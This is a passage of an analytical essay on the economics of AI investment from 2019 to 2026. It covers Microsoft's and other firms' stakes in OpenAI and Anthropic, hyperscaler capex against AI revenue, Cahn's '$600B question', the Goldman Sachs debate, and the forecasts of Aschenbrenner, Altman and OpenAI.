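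In early 2023, there was little evidence that customers would pay for AI. Sacra's *Considering the advanced state of OpenAI, what opportunities exist for competitors* put OpenAI on track for more than $200 million of revenue that year and described Anthropic's revenue as minimal. Later events have strengthened this part of the case for investing more than any other. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $87 million in January 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026.

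The weakest step in the case for investing is from revenue to profit, because anyone with enough money can use the scaling law. If two labs spend the same amount on similar methods, they should get models with similar prediction error, and competition between them may push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Cheaper rivals were already appearing in the spring of 2023. VentureBeat described a wave of open models that included Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on Meta's LLaMA.

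The counterargument is that few companies can pay for a frontier training run. VentureBeat also noted that startups were struggling to find enough specialized computers. PitchBook's 2026 assessment supports both sides. It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at only 6 to 12 months, but finds that the cost to a business of switching models lasts longer. Switching costs may let a lab keep customers after it loses its technical lead. They had not yet made Anthropic profitable in 2025, when its compute bill alone exceeded its revenue.

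### Microsoft's investments in OpenAI

The idea that more compute produces better AI was attracting money before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling-law formula. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI six months earlier. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. It hoped to work out how to earn those returns after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to expert level.

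Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. Merchant (2024) recounts in *AI Generated Business* that the plan was to build AGI and ask it how to generate a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to cover its computing costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It intended to license some of its technology instead.

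Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026, show that Microsoft needed persuading. GeekWire reported that it had turned down an earlier request for cheap computing, and that in January 2018 one executive was struggling to find an internal sponsor for a larger deal. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes executives who doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but did not want it to go to Amazon.

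By June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was worried about Google. In an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he told chief executive Satya Nadella that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. He thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief the same day and wrote that it explained why he wanted the deal with OpenAI.

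Scott's email is good evidence for the rivalry explanation, but it also contains a commercial argument. Models like BERT had just improved Google Search by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering. Search already made money, so Microsoft could see a use for larger models without assuming that people would pay for a chatbot.

Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2023 investment was about 50 times the $200 million that Sacra expected OpenAI to earn that year. According to GeekWire, Microsoft was already preparing this investment in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's popularity cannot have prompted the plan, though it may have helped to close the deal. In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

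The deal terms in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, California Insider reported, and the target would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. Ignoring the delay before payment, a return of seven times the stake breaks even if the chance of receiving it is 14 percent. The $92 billion was not a probability-weighted forecast. When Musk's lawyer remarked on its size, Nadella replied that the figure could also have been zero or negative.

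### The stakes in Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $124 million at launch and then $580 million within a year. Most of the $580 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later went bankrupt. Google then invested $300 million, according to *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, February 2023). Anthropic launched Claude the following month (Anthropic, 2025), so Google invested before Anthropic's main product was on sale.

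In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained company documents describing Anthropic's plan to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic wanted the money to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. The target was about five times the total of the three earlier investments in the company. Anthropic had almost no revenue, so it was asking investors to accept that AI with general abilities would sell in many markets at once.

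Amazon invested $1.25 billion that autumn. Fortune (2023) described a widespread view that Amazon's cloud business was trying to catch up with Microsoft and Google in AI, although it was by far the largest cloud provider.

| Date | Investment | Sum | The lab's revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $1 billion | None as of May 2019 |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion | More than $200 million expected for 2023 |
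| February 2023 | Google in Anthropic | $300 million | Minimal |
| Autumn 2023 | Amazon in Anthropic | $1.25 billion | About $87 million annualized in January 2024 |

These sums were all larger than past AI sales could justify. The three investors had large older businesses to draw on, and all of them sold cloud computing. They could therefore benefit even if the lab they funded never made a profit, because a lab rents computers and its models can attract other cloud customers. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion of revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, according to testimony that Quartz reported. That figure is before costs and still less than the $13 billion invested.

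### The sceptics' objection and the investors' reply

Sceptics object that a smooth error curve does not measure demand or profit. Merchant argues that the promise of AGI took the place of a business model at OpenAI. Years of very low interest rates had accustomed investors to companies such as Uber and WeWork, which promised enormous scale and lost money. On this account, talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise money and sell software whether or not AGI was near.

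The narrow version of the objection is correct, since someone who knew GPT-4's final loss in advance could not have worked out how many people would subscribe to ChatGPT or what they would pay. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about abilities when they compared the loss curve to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies produce it. Progress in AI also did not protect every developer financially. By April 2023 Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had reportedly spent a large part of the $100 million it raised in late 2022, and some investors were hesitant to invest more.

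Investors could reply that they did not need to predict demand precisely, because they could lose only what they put in and might gain many times more. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella as saying that the investments worked out "because we took the risk". Microsoft also invested in stages, so it could see what $1 billion had produced before it committed $10 billion.

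This defence is reasonable for the $1 billion but weaker for the $10 billion. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to do without one. Microsoft was therefore risking its own research as well as its money.

The case for investing in pursuit of a very large payout also depends on a probability that nobody could estimate well. If the payout is capped at 100 times the stake, an investment breaks even on average when the chance of the full payout is 1 percent, and loses 90 percent of its value on average when the chance is 0.1 percent. The scaling law made it less likely that a training run would fail technically, but investors could not use it to judge which of those two chances was closer to the truth. By 2024, people had begun to rely on forecasts of when AGI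 would arrive instead.

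## 2023 and 2024: capital spending rises ahead of AI revenue

Microsoft, Google and Amazon spent far more on their own buildings and equipment than on stakes in AI labs. Capital spending reported by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta (2025) and Microsoft totaled $141 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2024. At the end of 2024, the AI sales that companies had disclosed were running at about $20 billion a year.

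### Capex by company

All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex 2022 | Capex 2023 | Capex 2024 | Operating cash 2022 | Operating cash 2023 | Operating cash 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 101.7 | 125.3 |
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 | 46.8 | 84.9 | 115.9 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 71.1 | 91.3 |
| Microsoft | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 118.5 |
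| Total | 151 | 141 | 219 | 278 | 345 | 451 |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2024 figure covers July 2023 to June 2024. The figure also excludes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. RTÉ reported a total of $55.7 billion with those leases included. The fund manager Vanguard gives somewhat higher totals for the hyperscalers ($159 billion, $154 billion and $241 billion) but also shows a dip in 2023.

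That dip came in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In 2022, Amazon spent $17 billion more on capex than its operations brought in, and it cut capex by $11 billion the next year. Meta cut its capex by about $4 billion while laying off staff and closing offices (Meta, 2024). A company can reduce its total capex and still buy more AI chips, so the dip is not evidence that AI spending fell.

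### AI revenue in the same years

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic's was about $87 million at the start of 2024 and would have been near $1 billion by the end if it grew tenfold that year. Microsoft (2025) announced that its AI business had passed $13 billion in annualized revenue, up 175 percent, which implies about $4.7 billion the year before.

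The other cloud providers disclosed less. Alphabet (2025) named AI as one reason Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown 30 percent to $12 billion, but gave no figure for AI revenue. Amazon reported that sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose from $91 billion in 2023 to $108 billion in 2024, also without a figure for AI.

Disclosed AI revenue was running at about $7 billion a year at the end of 2023 and about $20 billion a year at the end of 2024. These totals exclude Google's and Amazon's AI revenue, and they may count OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for computing twice.

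AI revenue was growing much faster than capex in percentage terms, but it was far smaller in dollars. The four companies raised their capex by $78 billion in 2024. For the revenue-tied rule to explain that increase from the $7 billion of AI sales at the end of 2023, the constant a would have to be about 11. Even OpenAI, a heavy spender, spent only $1.80 on compute per dollar of revenue.

### How much of the capex was for AI

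None of the four companies reported AI capex separately. According to Constellation Research, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in July 2024 that cloud and AI made up nearly all of the company's capex, but that category includes ordinary cloud computing. About half of this spending went on data centre sites. Most of the rest paid for servers, which used both conventional processors and GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Meta's plans for 2024 likewise covered "both AI and non-AI hardware". Amazon also builds warehouses, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates that its cloud business, AWS, accounted for 44 percent of its capex over ten years.

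One way around this is to count all spending above an ordinary baseline as AI spending. In *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), the bank's software analyst Kash Rangan put the hyperscalers' extra spending at $60 billion to $80 billion above regular cloud capex. The $78 billion rise in 2024 falls within that range and equals 36 percent of that year's total. This method probably underestimates AI spending, because companies also moved money from ordinary equipment to AI. It could overestimate it if ordinary cloud spending was recovering from the cuts of 2023, as some of Amazon's surely was.

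### David Cahn's calculation

In September 2023, David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked in *AI’s $200B Question* how much revenue somebody would have to earn to justify Nvidia's sales. He started from Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, because the hyperscalers' accounts are vague about AI. He wanted to know how much of the building served real customers and how much was for expected future ones. He updated the numbers in June 2024 in *AI’s $600B Question*, also published by Sequoia.

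The calculation is short:

revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly sales / (g × (1 − m))

Here g is the chips' share of a data centre's total cost, and m is the margin the business using the chips needs to earn. Cahn set both at 50 percent, which multiplies Nvidia's sales by four.

| Step | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's annualized chip sales | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Doubled, for energy, buildings and other costs | $100 billion | $300 billion |
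| Doubled again, for a 50 percent margin | $200 billion | $600 billion |
| Assumed AI revenue | About $75 billion | About $100 billion |
| Gap | $125 billion | $500 billion |

Cahn deliberately assumed generous revenue, with $10 billion each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple and $5 billion each for six other companies. OpenAI was the only AI company with large sales of its own, at $1 billion a year in the first essay and $3.4 billion in the second.

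Cahn also noted that large cloud providers had recently accounted for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Half of $150 billion in annual sales would be $75 billion for chips, excluding the cost of buildings. If so, AI's share of hyperscaler capex was well above a third.

### Testing the assumptions

The $600 billion is revenue over the whole life of one year's chips, while the $100 billion compared with it is revenue for a single year. If companies buy the same amount every year for long enough, the mismatch doesn't matter, because several years' chips are then producing revenue at once. But Nvidia's sales had just tripled, so most of the chips were new. If they last six years, one year's purchases need to bring in $100 billion a year, and if they last three years, $200 billion. Cahn's "hole" was therefore much too large as a description of 2024, though there was still a hole, because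 disclosed AI sales were only $20 billion.

Much therefore depended on how long the chips stayed useful, and companies were lengthening their estimates. Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from January 2024, which cut one quarter's depreciation by about $0.9 billion. Meta moved to 5.5 years in January 2025 and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. Cahn thought the market was overestimating how well chips hold their value. Nvidia's next chip was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25 percent more money, or twice the computation per dollar. Owners of older chips would have to cut prices to compete, so chips depreciated over six years might not earn good rents for all six, even if they still worked.

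Cahn's assumption that chips account for half the cost is fairly well supported. When some readers objected to it, he replied that Nvidia had used the same 50 percent in a presentation to analysts. Microsoft's spending is also split about evenly between sites and servers, though that excludes electricity. But buildings outlast chips, and Hood expected Microsoft's sites to earn money for 15 years or more. If chips last six years and buildings 15, the first set of chips should bear only 40 percent of the building's cost. Applying that share to all non-chip costs lowers the revenue needed from $600 billion to $420 billion, but this overstates the reduction because electricity can't be reused.

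Cahn's 50 percent margin could be too low or too high. It covers the business that uses the chips, such as a startup, but allows nothing for the cloud company that rents them out. AWS's operating income was 37 percent of its sales in 2024, and Microsoft reported a gross margin of 71 percent on its cloud business, although that includes software such as Office. But competition could push margins down. Cahn expected this because renting out GPUs by the hour was becoming a commodity business, unlike owning the only railway between two cities.

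| Change to the June 2024 calculation | Revenue needed over the chips' life |
|---|---|
| None | $600 billion |
| The cloud company also earns AWS's 37 percent margin | About $950 billion |
| Later chips share the buildings | $420 billion |
| No margin for the end user | $300 billion |
| Later chips share the buildings, and no margin | $210 billion |

Even the last row works out to $35 billion a year over six years. That is more than all the AI sales disclosed by the end of 2024, and it includes no profit for anyone.

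Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejected this comparison. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he argued that AI would become a component of every product that contains software, so the right comparison was with the $5 trillion that the world spends on information technology. Nvidia's $50 billion was 1 percent of that. His argument reasonably suggests that sales labelled "AI" may be too narrow a measure. But buyers would still have to pay more for software with AI in it, or spend less on something else, and the 1 percent figure isn't evidence that they would.

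### The Goldman Sachs debate

In June 2024, Nathan and Grimberg also asked whether AI capex would ever pay off. Technology companies, utilities and others were set to spend about $1 trillion on it over the coming years.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected AI to bring only small economic gains within ten years. He started from a published estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that only 23 percent of such tasks would be worth automating within a decade, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments, AI tools had cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent. Since labour is only part of total costs, Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent, or 0.53 percent after allowing for harder tasks. His estimate for the gain in GDP was higher, at 0.9 percent, because automation also leads firms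 to invest more.

Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, used a similar method and estimated a productivity gain of about 9 percent and a GDP gain of 6.1 percent. He assumed that AI would eventually automate 25 percent of tasks as its cost fell. He also counted the output of workers who move to new jobs and of tasks that do not exist yet, which Acemoglu left out. These two choices explain more than 80 percent of the difference between their productivity estimates. History supports Briggs on new jobs, since 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but Acemoglu replied that this is "not a law of nature".

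In 2024, 0.9 percent of American GDP was about $260 billion and 6.1 percent was about $1.8 trillion. Cahn's $600 billion lies between the two. But neither economist was forecasting AI sales, which could differ from these amounts because customers keep part of any gain and can also pay for AI with money they save on wages.

Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, thought AI was too expensive. "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" he asked. The internet had been cheaper from the start than what it replaced, since Amazon could sell books without paying for shops. Covello's team had found that AI could update their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He doubted that costs would fall far while Nvidia had no serious competitor. He also expected companies to compete away any savings, because rivals could buy the same tool.

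Rangan replied that a server that cost $64,000 in 1997 had an equivalent at a fiftieth of the price within three years. He also liked that rich, established companies with cheap capital and many customers were leading the spending, whereas weak newcomers had led the boom of the late 1990s. His colleague Eric Sheridan pointed out that cloud companies were spending a little over 30 percent of their cloud revenue on capex, much as in earlier investment cycles. That ratio is reassuring about the companies' solvency but does not answer Covello's question, because most cloud revenue had nothing to do with AI.

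Covello's technical doubts have aged badly. He said that AI was not designed to solve complex problems, but by 2026 Anthropic was relying on Claude for most of its production code. He was more accurate about what would sustain spending. He said companies could keep running money-losing experiments as long as corporate profits held up, and he expected no cuts until the economy weakened. That prediction depends on cash from older businesses, so sceptics and optimists about AI could both accept it.

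### The risk of building too little

Covello thought the big companies had "no choice" but to spend, given the hype and their fear of missing out. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's July 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors the same month that he would rather build capacity too early than too late, because new data centres take so long to complete.

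The argument has a simple structure. Let p be the chance that demand turns out high, U the loss from having built too little and O the loss from having built too much. A company should build if

p × U > (1 − p) × O

If overbuilding would waste $10 billion and underbuilding would cost $100 billion, building makes sense whenever p is above 9 percent. A company can therefore be right to build a data centre it will probably not need. This reasoning is a form of the expected-return rule. But neither executive put numbers on U or O, and without them the same argument supports a budget of almost any size.

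Google Services, the Alphabet division that includes search and YouTube, made $121 billion of operating income in 2024. If rival chatbots took a tenth of that, Alphabet would lose $12 billion every year, compared with a $20 billion rise in capex. Fear of a competitor could therefore justify a good deal of spending even without a new AI product. Sheridan doubted that fear fully explained the spending, because Alphabet had declared itself an "AI-first" company in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, though he agreed that it had moved faster since.

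Investors did not always accept the argument. Meta's shares fell sharply after it announced plans to spend more on AI. A few months later, in July 2024, Microsoft's shares fell 7 percent on its spending forecast before recovering some of the loss.

### Claims of a capacity shortage

Microsoft defended its spending more concretely. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI as Demand Surges Across Cloud and Software*, Hood said that AI services had added eight percentage points to the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that demand still exceeded available capacity. Constellation Research reported that Alphabet said much the same of Google Cloud in February 2025.

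Cahn had written in June 2024 that the GPU shortage was over and that most people he spoke to could get chips without much delay. Both accounts may be true, since a startup could find chips to rent while Microsoft lacked finished buildings for its own. Whether there is a shortage also depends on the price, and some of the demand came from labs that were paying with investors' money. The claim of a shortage is still decent evidence that the new data centres were being used.

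Hood's description of the two halves of Microsoft's budget suggests that the company used more than one spending rule. It bought servers "based on demand signals", which is close to following revenue. It built sites to earn money over 15 years or more, and it could not have determined how large they should be from 2024 sales.

### Gains inside advertising and search

AI can also pay for itself by increasing a company's other revenue. Meta uses it to choose which posts and ads people see. Better choices keep people on the site longer, so Meta can show more ads. They also make each ad more likely to work, so advertisers bid more. In 2024 Meta showed 11 percent more ads at a 10 percent higher average price, and its advertising revenue rose by $29 billion to $161 billion. If AI caused an eighth of that increase, it brought Meta about as much revenue as OpenAI earned that year.

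Meta did not publish such a share, and other causes contributed, such as 5 percent growth in daily users. Its advertising revenue had also risen by $18 billion in 2023, when its capex fell, so that growth did not depend on that year's spending, although earlier investment may have helped. Still, Meta expected most of its 2025 capex to go to its core business, and chatbot subscriptions would be the wrong measure of the return on that money.

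Google's AI revenue was also becoming harder to separate from its other revenue. Constellation Research reported that Google had stopped charging separately for its Gemini AI model in Workspace, its office software, and raised the price of the business plans instead. Any money customers pay for Gemini this way appears as ordinary subscription revenue.

### Who paid

The hyperscalers could pay for their data centres without earnings from AI. Their capital spending was 41 percent of their operating cash flow in 2023 and 49 percent in 2024. Advertising was Alphabet's largest source of cash and brought in almost all of Meta's revenue. Amazon had cash from retail and its established cloud business, and Microsoft had cash from software.

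Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $144 billion on dividends and share buybacks in 2024, more than the $136 billion they spent on capex. They could have doubled their capex without AI revenue or borrowing by stopping those payments. Amazon paid no dividend and had $38 billion of free cash flow. All four companies were spending well below what they could fund, though by the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's figures, free cash flow had turned negative at three of them.

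However, spare cash does not explain when capital spending rose. In 2023, operating cash flow rose 24 percent while capital spending fell 7 percent. In 2024, operating cash flow rose 31 percent and capital spending rose 55 percent.

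## 2024 to early 2025: AGI forecasts become spending plans

The hyperscalers could have afforded to build far more than they did in 2024. Around that time, people in and around OpenAI began to argue for building more. They forecast when AGI would arrive, then estimated how much computing it would need and what that would cost. Some of these cost estimates exceeded the annual GDP of most countries.

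### Aschenbrenner's projections

An influential example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The chapter on investment, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, starts from the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which was increasing about tenfold every two years. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a cluster, or linked set of chips, equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Aschenbrenner estimated that this cluster cost $500 million and extended the trend to 2030. He also assumed that total AI investment would double every year.

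| Year | Largest cluster, in H100 equivalents | Cost of that cluster | Power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

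These costs are not comparable with Cotra's because Aschenbrenner counted the cost of building a cluster, while Cotra counted the cost of compute for one training run. Renting the GPT-4 cluster for the training run would have cost about $100 million, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's figure for building it.

Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion estimate for the cluster is also a little high on his own assumptions. A cluster with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion if chips did not improve. He assumed that a dollar would buy 35 percent more computation each year, which over eight years cuts the cost elevenfold, to about $450 billion. He described his numbers as rough, and on a trend this steep, an error of a factor of two shifts the date by less than a year.

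Aschenbrenner thought societies had spent much more than the cost of the Apollo programme, which Carey and Cotra had treated as roughly the most a society would spend. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors put about 40 percent of a year's GDP into British railways. By comparison, $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027 would be about 3 percent of American GDP. He thought willingness to spend was no longer the main limit on training clusters, and developers would have more trouble finding electricity.

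He expected AI revenue to persuade companies to invest on this scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If it kept doubling at that pace, he reckoned, it would reach $10 billion around the start of 2025, and by mid-2026 a company such as Google or Microsoft could be earning $100 billion a year from AI. Each of the big technology companies would then be willing to invest many hundreds of billions. (The arithmetic is generous. Going from $2 billion to $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, which gives December 2026.)

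Aschenbrenner thought AI revenue could reach $100 billion a year without AGI. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paying subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year. At the time, Microsoft was charging businesses $30 a month for such an add-on, a price that would bring in $42 billion a year from the same number of people. His case for revenue beyond $100 billion relied on AI that could do the work of an office employee. Companies pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a small part of that work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

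In this account, revenue matters mainly as evidence of future returns. Aschenbrenner expected investment to outpace sales as long as "the returns on the last GPU order keep materializing". He recalled that he and some colleagues used to build models with an "AI wakeup", a moment when people notice what AI can do and spend more on it. He thought that moment had come in 2023. Davidson's model has a similar trigger.

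### How the projections fared

| Projection | For | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment of about $300 billion (one doubling from 2024) | 2025 | Five hyperscalers spent $381 billion on capex, some of it unrelated to AI |
| AI investment of about $500 billion | 2026 | Forecast capex of $755 billion at the same five companies |
| Largest cluster of about 300,000 H100 equivalents | Mid-2025 | Largest disclosed clusters had 100,000 to 200,000 chips |
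| Largest cluster of about 1 gigawatt | 2026 | OpenAI planned 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, with two of eight data centres running by autumn 2025 |
| $10 billion of annualized AI revenue | Early 2025 | Microsoft had $13 billion in January 2025, and OpenAI reached $10 billion by June |
| $100 billion of annualized AI revenue at one company | Mid-2026 | Anthropic had $65 billion at the end of July |

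Aschenbrenner's investment forecast was about right for 2025 and too low for 2026. If ordinary capex stayed near its 2022 level of about $150 billion, the five hyperscalers spent some $230 billion on AI in 2025, and other buyers added to that. Epoch AI describes 2026 AI capex as approaching $1 trillion, about twice his figure. He was also right to worry about electricity. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the wait for large gas turbines reached six years.

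His revenue forecast was too high, but the error was small for a forecast of a fiftyfold rise. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August 2026. It cautions that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its own share.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest budgets to come after one company reached $100 billion in AI revenue, but companies adopted those budgets before any of them had reached that level. Either they needed less evidence than he supposed, or something other than AI revenue persuaded them.

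### Altman's argument that exponential spending can pay

Sam Altman made a more abstract case for spending in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the "socioeconomic value" of steadily rising intelligence grows super-exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

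The claim about logarithms is a loose version of the scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in resources C adds one unit of intelligence I:

I = log₁₀ C

Suppose that each extra unit of intelligence multiplies value V by a constant b. Then

V = V₀ × b^I = V₀ × C^(log₁₀ b)

Value grows at least as fast as cost only if b is at least 10. If b is 3, value grows roughly with the square root of spending, so each larger model returns less value per dollar than the one before.

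The table shows five models, each costing ten times as much as the last. The first costs $1 billion and produces $2 billion of value. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Value, if each step adds 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Value, if each step triples it | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 162 |
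| Value, if each step multiplies it by 10 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Value, if the steps multiply it by 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Only the last row is super-exponential, because its multiplier keeps growing. Investors in that row lose $38 billion on the second and third models, roughly break even on the fourth, and make a large profit on the fifth. Super-exponential value therefore doesn't guarantee that the next model is worth building. Nor is it necessary, since an ordinary exponential with b = 10 is profitable at every step. Altman's conclusion depends on value growing about as fast as spending over the next few steps, and he gave no data on that.

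As a rough guide, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 9.5 times between 2023 and 2025 and its annualized revenue about ten times, which is close to the borderline case of b = 10. However, OpenAI started from a loss, and if that loss had stayed at a fixed ratio to revenue, it would have grown tenfold too. The ratio improved in 2025, when revenue grew 3.5 times and the operating loss grew 2.4 times, from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion, according to leaked accounts reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). New users also contributed to the revenue, so it doesn't measure the value of intelligence alone.

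A bigger problem is that Altman was writing about value to society, while a developer can justify investing only by the value it expects to keep. In the row where value rises tenfold, value is always twice the cost, so the developer has to keep more than half of it to make a profit. Altman compared AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. That outcome would be good for the world but unattractive to shareholders. If prices also fall by nine-tenths in a year, as he claimed, a developer has little time to recover the cost of training a model.

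### OpenAI's revenue projections

OpenAI gave its investors more specific numbers. In September 2024, *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) described financial documents that put 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and the year's loss at roughly $5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years* covers the later years of the same plan. OpenAI then raised its long-range projections twice, as reported first in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* and then in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026).

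| Date of projection | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 100 | |
| April 2025 | | | | 125 | 174 |
| February 2026 | | | | | Over 280 |
| Result | 3.7 | 13.1 | On course for more than 27 | | |

The result for 2026 is an estimate. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, which implies at least $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third, the last three quarters of the year will total about $27 billion.

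OpenAI has beaten its short-range revenue forecasts. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. OpenAI's cost forecasts were less accurate. Its operating loss for 2024 was nearly $9 billion rather than the forecast $5 billion, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are much harder to assess. The Information advised OpenAI to stop issuing them, citing the investor Jim Chanos, who had suggested that they might be "just guesses". The Decoder reported Epoch AI's finding that no American company had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales in less than seven years. OpenAI was planning to do it in three or four. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, so the historical record is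 now weak evidence against such forecasts. OpenAI's forecast of $280 billion in 2030 also requires slower growth than the company had in 2025, about 85 percent a year instead of about 250 percent.

OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising in 2030, up from $2.5 billion in 2026, according to Axios (2026). That is more than a third of the projected total, and Google and Meta already earn more than $100 billion from advertising without AGI.

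### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced a much larger spending plan, the Stargate Project. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle and two investment companies, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances.

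At the White House, President Trump and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, described the $500 billion differently. Trump promised "$500 billion at least", according to Just Security, while Son said that investment would start at $100 billion and that $500 billion was a goal (Fortune, 2025). According to press reports later that week, SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion. Their combined $38 billion was less than 8 percent of the announced sum, and even the initial $100 billion depended on money from others.

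No plausible rule tying spending to revenue would produce these figures. Spending $500 billion over four years means $125 billion a year, or 34 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The $19 billion OpenAI promised was itself five times that revenue, and the company made a large loss in 2024. On the autumn 2024 projections, assuming steady growth between the published years, OpenAI's revenue from 2025 to 2028 would total about $140 billion, still well short of $500 billion. The data centres would keep working after 2028, but to justify the spending, their backers had to believe the later, less certain part of the forecast.

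OpenAI later announced still larger plans. Ghaffary reported in February 2026 that the company had spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over the coming years, but was now telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures may cover different periods, so the change is not necessarily a cut.

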